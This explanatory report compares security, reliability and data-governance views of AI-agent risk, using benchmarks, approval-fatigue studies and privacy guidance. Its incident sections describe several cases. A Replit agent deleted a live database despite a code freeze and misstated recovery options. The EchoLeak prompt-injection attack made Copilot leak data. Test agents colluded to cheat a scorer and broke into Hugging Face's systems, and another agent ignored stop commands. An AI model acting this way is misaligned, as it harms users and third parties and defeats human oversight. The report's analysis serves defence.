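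| Safety | A language model checks each run for broken rules and rates the severity | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common violation |

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months, but overall reliability (the average of the first three dimensions) improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. In the latest round, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

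The predictability results matter most to a company that wants its agent to ask for help. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table completed 80% of its tasks, but its confidence ratings scored 0.54 at separating its successes from its failures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sending low-confidence cases to a person would have missed many of the agent's mistakes.

The study used a narrow sample of two benchmarks, and the researchers ran each with only one agent program. Developers have since released stronger models. The study shows that rising accuracy did not bring a matching rise in reliability over those two years, but it does not show that rising accuracy can't do so.

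### Testing before release and checking results

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a company require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its test environment. In *New Paper*, they put the accuracy needed for high-stakes autonomous work between 99.9% and 99.999%, but showing that an agent is this reliable takes many runs. If an agent completes *n* independent runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing 99.9% accuracy therefore takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. Few companies could run that many realistic trials, and the result would hold only for tasks like those in the test.

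After release, ordinary code can compare the result of an action with what the task required, such as whether a refund matches the original payment, but somebody has to know what to check. In a case that Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe, an agent from the company Lovable wrote a login guard with reversed logic that admitted the people it should have blocked. No check in the publishing process caught the error, though a test that tried to log in as a stranger would have. More than 170 applications were published with the flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records.

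People may also trust such checks too much. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research in which developers sometimes took passing tests as evidence that an agent's code was correct when they found the code hard to review.

### Confirmation and approval fatigue

Checking an irreversible action afterward is too late to prevent harm, so many agents ask for approval first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate with three stages. One set of rules blocks dangerous actions, another approves low-risk actions, and a person decides the rest. The rules sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do.

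The main objection is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the most direct measurement. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of prompts.

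Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with an automated classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even so, the results suggest that adding a tired reviewer to the classifier would have helped very little, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier let through.

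*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains, so even a more attentive user would not learn much from the prompt.

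In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments per review fell by 22%. Reviewers did not become more lenient toward human-written code in the same projects. The study did not directly measure the quality of the agents' code, so some of the extra approvals may have been deserved.

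Despite fatigue, people still engage with decisions that are less frequent and have more substance. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though some of the plan rejections probably reflect taste. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also cites data showing that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. Confirmation seems most useful for a few consequential steps, with a prompt that shows the effect of the action. In the invented leak, the prompt would show the recipient's employer next to the name.

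### Checkpoints and undo

Undoing an agent's actions limits the damage from mistakes that get past every check. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its working environment. Both must be restored together, because if only the files were restored, the agent would act on changes that no longer exist. After a rewind, the agent keeps information from the failed attempt and tries again.

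Rollback works only in an environment the system controls. It can restore a folder but can't recall an email from a freight company's inbox. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while exploring the booking system. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it couldn't restore the member's place. The PocketOS agent deleted the backups along with the database in about nine seconds.

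Companies therefore have to arrange for recovery before the agent starts, for instance by keeping backups that its credentials can't delete. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should also tell users whether they could recover from an action.

### The 695-incident taxonomy

Wang, Zhu and colleagues asked what people could see, stop or reverse when an agent failed. They started with 3,754 records from two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository. After searching by product name, tag and title and removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They excluded 255 that involved no agent, no actual failure or no breakdown between an agent and a person, which left 695 incidents.

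Two researchers drafted categories from a random sample of 200 incidents and revised them over more than sixteen rounds. An incident could belong to several categories. The researchers then each coded the same 139 incidents independently, and their agreement ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the categories on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance. They also rated the agent's autonomy as low if a person took part in each of its contributions and high if the agent led the work.

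| Stage | Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Agent exceeds what the user delegated | 261 | 91 |
| | Unclear source of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Unclear role of the agent | 88 | 25 |
| | Too little control for the user | 81 | 36 |
| | Too little visibility | 38 | 19 |
| When something goes wrong | Nobody notices the failure in time | 152 | 38 |
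| | No time to intervene | 60 | 54 |
| | Attempt to stop or hand over fails | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Behaviour drifts | 56 | 13 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |
| | Delegated authority spreads | 44 | 28 |

All twelve modes occurred at both levels of autonomy, but in different forms. At low autonomy, the person usually had a wrong answer to dispute, while at high autonomy the agent had often already changed something. For example, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of an alignment director at Meta and continued despite repeated stop commands from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process.

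The taxonomy supports the reliability framing in one respect, because many of the incidents involved an ordinary request and no attacker. However, Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the form of a failure less to the model's competence than to the agent's configuration, meaning how much the agent does between points where a person is involved. For example, Operator could not have bought the eggs if it had been configured only to report prices.

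The counts don't show how common each failure is. News coverage favours severe cases, consumer products and English-language stories, and companies rarely publicise the errors they catch internally. Of 280 sampled records that the search had passed over, 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 overall. High-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years, so differences between the two autonomy levels may partly reflect newer products.

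The study also defines agents broadly enough to include companion chatbots, Alexa speakers and Tesla's Autopilot, and some of its cases involve attackers. The 695 incidents are therefore not a count of accidents by agents that choose and call tools.

### Whether better models will remove the problem

Some evidence favours the optimistic view. In Princeton's table, the least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its tasks, and the most accurate did so in about 1%. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, and they note that a straight line through their results reaches full reliability in about three years. They doubt the trend will stay linear because they expect, but do not claim to have shown, that each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be as hard as the one before.

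Users also respond to better models by giving them longer tasks. If every step must succeed and steps fail independently, an agent with 99% success per step completes 37% of 100-step tasks, and one with 99.9% completes 37% of 1,000-step tasks. Anthropic promotes its automated approvals partly as a way to leave models running for hours. The failure rate per task may therefore stay level as models improve, and each failure may involve more work.

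The remaining errors could also be harder to catch. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, discusses an "Error Depth Hypothesis" that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are bad at correcting on their own. The evidence for this proposed explanation is still thin.

Better models will probably make familiar mistakes rarer, especially on short tasks with clear rules. A stronger model might well have asked which Dana Marsh the employee meant. But it would not have made Antigravity's deletion recoverable, so a company still needs limits and backups wherever one mistake could do serious damage.

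### Opponents, access and rare disasters

Reliability tests provide little evidence of how an agent will handle an attacker. An agent that follows the same planted instruction on every run is perfectly consistent, which makes the attack easier to repeat. Good average results on ordinary requests don't show how the agent will respond to the one input an attacker chooses.

The framing also draws attention away from access that nobody should have granted, such as the agent's access to the customer list in the third version of the invented leak. The PocketOS agent used a token that the company had issued for managing internet domains but that also gave control over the live database. A reliability team might train the agent to handle such tokens more carefully, but removing the token's control over the database would have prevented the deletion however the model behaved.

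Averages can hide rare, irreversible errors, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score. Their separate safety score can still hide these errors, even though it weights violations by severity. It is 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that commits low-severity violations in 4% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one that commits high-severity violations in 1%.

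Some errors are so rare that the test will probably miss them. Running each of the study's 191 tasks five times gives 955 runs per model. A disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks has about a 9% chance of occurring at least once in those runs. A company that gives its agent 1,000 tasks a day would see one about every ten days.

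## Agent risk as a data-governance problem

In the third version of the invented leak, the agent attached the customer list because its account could open the folder. The data-governance framing treats this as the typical case. In this framing, harm arises because an agent can reach, combine, keep or send data without a proper basis, even if nobody attacks it and the model works as its developers intended.

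AIUniti's *Why Prompt Injection Is Not the Biggest Risk in Your AI Stack* uses a hypothetical case to argue for this priority. An employee at a financial firm asks an assistant about the procedures for taking on clients. The assistant's search is too broad, so its answer includes confidential details about one client from the sales database. An injection detector would not flag this. AIUniti also warns that an agent can piece together a detailed picture of a company over dozens of legitimate searches, or carry one client's data into another client's session. AIUniti sells monitoring software and gives no figures on how often any of this happens.

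### Privacy law and the classification of records

Data-protection law restricts how people use data as well as who may see it. PCPD's *Privacy Commissioner’s Office (1) Follows up on Three Cases Involving Misuse* (2026), a notice from Hong Kong's privacy regulator, describes three domestic workers who gave their employers' names, addresses and phone numbers to lenders when applying for loans. The workers had good reason to know the addresses, but the regulator found that they had broken the rule against using personal data for a new, unrelated purpose without the consent of the person concerned. An AI agent with a valid login can break the same rule if it uses the data it can access for an unrelated purpose. The regulator published guidance on AI agents and personal data the same day.

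The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) combines this purpose limit with data minimisation, the principle that an organisation should process only the personal data it needs. The Spanish data protection authority, AEPD, gives an example of minimisation in its 2026 guidance on agents. An agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one name. Asking the organiser answers the question without exposing the other guests' details.

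The framing also draws on how governments and companies classify records. Virginia ODGA, the US state's data governance office, lists the typical labels as Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted, which an organisation assigns according to the data's sensitivity, value and legal requirements. People who handle classified information also follow a need-to-know rule, which AEPD applies to each step of an agent's work. For example, when an agent answers an email, the step that checks the grammar doesn't need the recipient's name, while the step that sends the message needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the text.

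According to BCG, a consultancy that sells advice on data governance, privacy staff typically handle legal compliance, security staff defend against breaches, and a data governance team oversees data classification. A single agent can involve all three teams.

### One request through six controls

Suppose the hypothetical company now has the usual data controls. The employee again asks the agent to send the September files to Dana Marsh at the freight company, and the customer list is still in the folder.

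1. **Inventory.** A catalogue records that the list exists, where it is and who owns it.
2. **Sensitivity label.** The owner, or software that scans files for personal data, marks the list Confidential.
3. **Access check at retrieval.** Before the search system returns a file, it checks whether the agent's account may open it.
4. **Purpose limit.** The company has approved the use of delivery schedules for arranging freight, but not the use of customers' order histories.
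5. **Inspection of outgoing data.** Data-loss prevention (DLP) software checks the email and blocks any Confidential attachment addressed to an outsider.
6. **Log.** The system records which files the agent opened, for which request, and where it sent them.

Any one of steps 3 to 5 could stop the leak, but each depends on earlier work. The inventory is difficult because much of a company's information is in emails, meeting recordings and reports, which have no fixed format. If nobody has catalogued the list, it probably has no label for the DLP software to act on.

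Whether an agent passes the access check depends on whose permissions it uses. A salesperson is allowed to open the customer list, so an agent that inherits their permissions will pass. AIUniti recommends giving each agent its own role. This helps if the agent has a narrow job, but an assistant that serves the whole sales department needs access to nearly everything the department uses. AEPD therefore advises organisations to define the permitted data sources separately for each kind of processing.

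The purpose limit is the hardest step to automate, because a file system normally stores who may read a file but not why. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, warned in January 2026 that organisations may define purposes too broadly in order to accommodate general-purpose agents. If the approved purpose is "assisting the sales team", almost any use of the customer list qualifies. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), summarising the ICO's report, advises clients to set a specific purpose for each processing activity.

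Lawyers disagree about whether existing law is adequate for this. Minssen's September 2026 analysis, *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argues that open-ended agents pose a fundamental challenge to laws built on consent and purpose limitation. AEPD is less worried. In its example, an agent arranges an employee's business trip using the same data and services as an office assistant would, so the basic legal analysis is the same. The comparison works well for an agent with one defined job, but less well for one that chooses its own subtasks, because the company can't list in advance what that agent will use the data for.

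A full log of an agent's work is itself a problem because it contains copies of the sensitive data the agent handled. AEPD suggests that shared components, such as the language model, record only the origin and type of each request. The content can go into a separate log for each kind of processing, with its own retention period.

### Summaries and combinations

Labels work best when files stay intact, but agents constantly produce new text. Suppose the employee asks for a short overview of September instead of the files. The agent reads the customer list and writes to Marsh that two named restaurants have doubled their orders. Unless the software copies the list's label to the message, label-based DLP software will let it through. Polygraf AI's *How to Build a Data Classification Policy for AI Systems*, from another vendor, describes this failure and notes that most classification policies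 don't cover derived data. BCG likewise warns that an agent's output can be as sensitive as its sources and still go unclassified.

One remedy, similar to the data-flow tracking in CaMeL and FIDES, is to give new text the strictest label of anything the agent has read. But one confidential file opened early in a long session would then make everything the agent wrote afterward confidential, and employees would soon ask for exceptions. Another remedy is to inspect the content itself. AEPD suggests filtering data between the agent's steps, possibly with small language models. A filter can easily recognise an account number, but it would have more trouble with a sentence about restaurants that is sensitive only because of who receives it.

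Inheriting labels doesn't protect information that becomes sensitive only when records are combined. Suppose an agent writes a summary for an employee using records of a director's trip to Leeds, a meeting with a merger lawyer and a budget line for new shop signs in Leeds. Each record is labelled Internal, but together they suggest that the company is about to buy a competitor there, and that information should be Confidential. The summary is labelled Internal because that is the strictest label on any source. Every access check is also correct, because the employee is entitled to open each record.

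A company could limit how much data an agent collects for one task. AEPD recommends circuit breakers that automatically interrupt an agent when it accesses data on a large scale. These would stop an agent that copied the whole customer database, but not one that collected three short records.

### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Even a correct label on an unaltered document can fail to protect it. In January 2026, customers reported that Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that searches a user's work files and email, was summarising messages labelled confidential. The customers had set data loss prevention (DLP) rules to prevent this. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) dates the first report to 21 January. In an advisory on 3 February, Microsoft blamed a code error that affected only the Sent Items and Drafts folders, and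 a week later the company was rolling out a fix.

The article's author tested the corrected rule with a confidential email about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. The author noted that Microsoft could easily have run such a test on the Sent Items folder before release.

Microsoft said the error gave nobody access to information they were not already authorised to see, DIGIT reported. But the customers' rules were meant to keep certain emails out of Copilot even when the user could open them. Known harm was limited. Microsoft's notice also appeared on a support site for staff of England's National Health Service, which told the BBC that no patient information had been exposed, according to TahawulTech.

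Even when the software works as designed, a label can block Copilot in some apps but not others. According to Microsoft documentation quoted in CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security*, content excluded from Copilot in certain Office apps remains available to it in Teams and Copilot Chat. A manager who tests a label only in Word could therefore wrongly conclude that it blocks Copilot everywhere.

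The folder in the invented leak shows a different problem, over-sharing, in which more people can open a file than need it. The file may have no label, and the access check passes because the permissions allow access. Before the company had an agent, an employee had to know about the folder or come across it. An agent that searches everything it can access can find the file for anyone who asks a related question. This exposure is hard to count because it looks like authorised use in the logs.

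Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery setting hides chosen SharePoint sites from Copilot. Office365ITPros recommends it to all organisations that use Copilot. An administrator still has to know which sites contain sensitive files, and hiding a site from Copilot doesn't correct the site's permissions.

### IBM's figures on access controls and unapproved AI

Many vendors and consultants cite IBM's annual *Cost of a Data Breach* report to argue for stronger data controls. The Ponemon Institute studied 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026 for the latest edition, which IBM sponsored and analysed (IBM, 2026). The researchers conducted 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control*. The previous edition covered 600 organisations (IBM, 2025).

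| Share of breached organisations | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Had a security incident involving an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Had an incident involving unapproved AI tools | 20% | 43% |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |

The two editions drew different samples, so the changes between them don't show what happened at any particular company. The 2026 figure of 92% represents roughly 116 of the 126 organisations that had an AI incident. It has no direct comparison group, but IBM also reports that 40% of all 602 organisations used access controls on AI models and data. If both questions measured the same thing, 8% of the organisations with an AI incident would have had such controls, compared with about 49% of the others. However, the questions are worded differently, and an organisation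 that has just had an AI incident may be more likely to judge its controls inadequate.

The 92% figure also gives the data-governance framing less support than it seems to. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications, so the figure excludes incidents with no attacker, the cases that most distinguish this framing. It also covers AI systems in general, not just agents. The survey does suggest that access and configuration matter when somebody attacks. The two most common types of AI incident, at 27% each, were misconfigured cloud services and compromised interfaces, applications or plug-ins. But prompt injection incidents cost more, averaging $5.89 million compared with $5.25 million for cloud misconfigurations.

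IBM has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells identity, encryption and data-security products. Emerging Europe adds that the sample was not statistical, that organisations reported on their own governance, and that the researchers estimated costs instead of taking them from financial records. Identity and access management was associated with breach costs about $226,000 below average, but the study can't show that it caused the difference.

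The figures on unapproved AI, often called shadow AI, are more relevant to data governance. Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches, and 49% of shadow AI incidents led to data loss or compromise. An employee who pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account can bypass the catalogue, the retrieval check and the company's log at once.

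Stricter approval may make this worse. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports on interviews that Amazon Web Services (AWS) conducted with 154 executives. Some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. The Brazilian bank Bradesco instead asks a few set questions about each AI project, such as whether it uses personal data and whether a person must stay involved. Each combination of answers has a fixed set of controls. Markovic also cites an AWS-commissioned survey in which only 10% of European businesses had a data governance strategy. AWS sells the cloud services on which many companies would build such controls.

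### OWASP's list and the regulators

OWASP (2026) published a guide to data security in generative AI in March. OWASP's *GenAI Data Security Initiative* lists the guide's 21 risks and describes them as a taxonomy that follows data through a system, not as a top ten. Several match the problems above. Over-broad context windows and overreaching browser assistants concern what an agent can reach. Others cover data leaking between users' conversations, excess data that monitoring tools collect, and data that agents exchange with plug-ins. One entry covers classification and governance.

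Each entry also describes an attack scenario and the attacker's capabilities, so the guide presents data governance partly in security terms. The over-shared folder example fits this format poorly because its hypothetical leak had no attacker. The guide groups its recommended safeguards into three tiers, from foundational to advanced, so a small company can start without building everything. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second in OWASP's separate 2026 list for language-model applications, SC Media reports.

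Regulators have focused on purpose and access. The ICO's January report gives examples of poorly implemented agents, including agents with no clear purpose and agents connected to databases they don't need for their tasks. It emphasises that organisations remain responsible for the agents they deploy. Inside Privacy notes that the report sets out early thinking and is explicitly not formal guidance.

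AEPD goes into more technical detail, especially on memory. A customer service agent might store past complaints to answer later ones better. AEPD asks organisations to consider whether that memory needs the earlier customers' personal data, and whether to separate memories by task, user and case. It also recommends deletion deadlines and a way for people to exercise their legal rights over stored data. It suggests requiring an express action by the user for large transfers or disclosures to third parties, where the process calls for it. In the invented leak, that step would have given the employee a chance to notice the 800 customer records, provided the confirmation prompt listed the attachments.

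Regulators have also begun to approach companies directly. The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission said on 4 December 2026 that it had spent recent weeks in contact with global technology companies about agents (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026). It is the lead GDPR supervisor for those companies, so its position could affect products across the EU.

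### Authorised deletion and poor judgement

Labels and access rules protect the confidentiality of data better than its integrity (whether it stays correct) or its availability (whether people can still get to it). Suppose an agent has permission to maintain a customer database, every table has the right label, and maintenance is an approved purpose. The agent misreads a request to clear out test records and deletes the live ones. It has broken no rule on classification, access or purpose. Nobody has seen anything they shouldn't have, and data loss prevention (DLP) software has nothing to block because no data has left the company.

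Data governance in the broader sense does cover this danger. OWASP's guide has entries on data integrity, data availability in AI pipelines and deliberate poisoning. AEPD recommends human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletion, and advises organisations to consider how they could reverse an agent's changes. But a reliability team would choose the same approval and recovery measures, and a company that equates data governance with labels and permissions could easily leave them out.

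BCG prioritizes data quality because an agent can act on a faulty record before anyone intervenes. Accurate records would prevent some of those mistakes, but an agent can also make a bad decision with good data. The agent that overpaid for the journalist's eggs already had enough information to tell that the price was high.

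## Three incidents read under each framing

Each version of the invented leak was designed to fit one framing, but real incidents rarely fit a single framing. This section uses three well-documented cases to examine how far each framing would have led a company to a control that worked. Researchers have rebuilt the Replit case offline, but most claims about what would have prevented these incidents are inferred from how each control works.

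### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a service in which customers describe an application and an agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025, the agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, who heads the software-business community SaaStr, had been building with it for nine days. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page dates the deletion to 18 July. Nobody has reported an attacker, so this was a no-attacker failure, in which an agent does harm without a hostile party being involved.

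The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually and suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr describes the episode as an attempt at concealment, but the public facts don't establish whether it was. The agent's later statement that it "panicked instead of thinking", quoted by Tom's Hardware, is weak evidence because a model asked to explain its failure writes a plausible explanation, which may not match the actual cause.

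A team that put input security first would have looked for planted text and found none, and a filter would have changed nothing. A stricter design such as CapLite might have helped by accident. SaaStr reports that the agent issued its destructive commands after some database queries came back empty, and with CapLite an empty result couldn't have added a deletion to the plan. But such designs handle coding agents badly, because a coding agent usually has to react to what it finds.

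The reliability framing fits the most visible cause, since the model misjudged the situation and broke an explicit instruction. The freeze was a safeguard, but it existed only as text in a conversation, so the model could disregard it. Ordinary software that refused all changes during a freeze would have prevented the deletion. An approval prompt that named the live database would probably have worked too, because Lemkin had just forbidden changes. After nine days of prompts, though, he might have approved out of habit, as most testers in Anthropic's study did.

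Someone who started from data governance would have asked why an agent doing development work could reach live records. SaaStr calls that access the biggest issue. With separate databases for development and live use, the same commands would have destroyed only test data. Sensitivity labels and checks on outgoing data would not have helped.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable", according to The Stack, and announced fixes that addressed both reliability and data access. Replit would separate the databases automatically, improve rollback, enforce freezes and add a planning-only mode for discussing changes without risking live code. Separation is the strongest of these fixes because it protects the live data even if the model errs and the user isn't watching. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported that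 separation was in beta testing. According to Replit's current documentation, applications on its newer database system get a separate live database when they need one. Owners of applications on the older system can create one when they publish, so some older applications may still lack this protection.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim found a flaw, EchoLeak, that let an outsider make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data by emailing one of its employees. The employee didn't have to click on anything, only use Copilot as usual afterward. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw before Aim published it in June and said that no customers were affected. The vulnerability's public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), includes a US government assessment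 that lists exploitation as "none". EchoLeak was therefore a demonstrated attack and not a realized harm (a consequence that a real party suffered).

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists four conditions for the attack: an email from the attacker, Copilot's access to the organisation's content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a path by which data could leave. Removing any one of them would have stopped the attack. A security team would probably begin with the email, an AI engineering team with how the model handled instructions in retrieved text, and a data team with Copilot's access and the path by which data could leave.

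*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the researchers' email got past a classifier Microsoft had already deployed to detect injected instructions. Buying another filter might therefore have achieved little. Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss told Goldman that the long-term remedy was either added controls or a new design that separates instructions from data. A system like CaMeL, with suitable policies, would probably have stopped the attack. Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar separation but acknowledge that if Copilot keeps outside mail apart from internal documents, it may ignore some information the user needs.

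Copilot also failed in the reliability sense, because it followed a stranger's instructions instead of serving its user. Ordinary reliability tests would probably have missed this. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, and an employee is very unlikely to write such an email by chance. There was also no obvious place for an approval prompt, because the user had asked only for information and never saw a step that looked like sending data.

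The data controls would have had mixed effects. Copilot would have passed an access check because it could read only what the employee could read. Least privilege, also a remedy in the Replit case, would have reduced the amount of data at risk, but anything Copilot could still read could have leaked. Inspecting outgoing data was more promising, but Microsoft had safeguards there too, and the attack got around them.

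A customer can't always add this inspection itself. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that succeeded in all of its researchers' repeated tests. The data left from the provider's servers, so monitoring software on the customer's computers might have recorded nothing.

The official records of EchoLeak also reflect different judgements about the problem. The flaw is described in the entry's title as information disclosure, but its technical category is injection. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. According to GCVE's record, the scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw affected resources beyond the vulnerable component and slightly compromised data integrity, while the database's analysts judged that it did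 neither. Both rated the loss of confidentiality as high.

Uncertainty about who should act may also have slowed the fix. Microsoft took five months to fix the vulnerability, which Gruss considered very long. According to Goldman, Gruss attributed the delay to the vulnerability being new and to the time it took to involve the right teams and teach them about it. This is one outsider's account, but it fits the point that a threat framing has to name a responsible team.

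### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two staff members from the independent AI evaluator METR and a researcher from Redwood Research work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

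The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some of them, usually ones with impossible tasks, began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

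According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

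The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test's scorer worked. METR used a model to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing for several motives per agent. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. Many agents had already worked out the hidden string by a forbidden route but believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the string, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

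Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR searched all the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human.

The broad course of events is well supported, but the counts of motives are rougher because METR had no time to check the classifications closely. The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and it can't rule out that Sol misrepresented some of them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information, although METR reports that no unexplained redaction mattered to its conclusions.

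### How far the framings fit the break-in

No outsider planted instructions, and the agent that started the main message board was looking for help with its own task. But input security helps explain how the attack spread. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In METR's sample, 25 of the 100 agents joined at least partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Fewer might have joined if the agents had treated one another's messages as untrusted text. OpenAI is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, but this training would not have stopped the agents that began looking for ways to cheat on their own initiative.

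Containment, which is ordinary security work, also failed in the break-in. The security team had to contain the agent itself, whereas defences against prompt injection protect the agent from outsiders.

OpenAI's first response shows how much this difference can matter. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in the shared system. The security team blocked a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the system, which also erased the agents' messages. The company then resumed its tests. By 8 July, agents had found other routes and set up a new message board.

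The team had repaired a software flaw, but the agents still had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat. A separate team had noticed message-board activity in late May, and OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders of the July response didn't know of the board or its significance. We therefore can't tell whether the leaders chose too narrow a repair because of how they saw the problem or because they lacked information.

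The data governance framing explains less. The agents sought private datasets mostly for clues about the scorer or their tasks. Hugging Face already restricted access to the data, but the agents broke through. A purpose limit doesn't restrain an agent that knowingly works outside its assignment unless separate software enforces the limit and can withstand an attack.

### Unsanctioned aims

The break-in points to the danger of an agent pursuing an aim nobody sanctioned, which none of the three framings puts at its centre. OpenAI asked its agents to solve security tasks, but they set out to deceive a scorer, and some began gathering access and credentials to benefit the group. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents in which agents escaped their test environments to cheat, and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies.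 METR wants investigators to ask what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

One could reply that this is just another reliability failure, because the model made a wrong decision and no hostile outsider was involved. OpenAI's own analysis partly supports this reply. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training then reinforced it. Its models also rarely gave up. Before the incident, none of them had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which is a familiar kind of reliability work.

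OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. This suggests that developers can reduce such behaviour without first establishing what the agent was trying to achieve.

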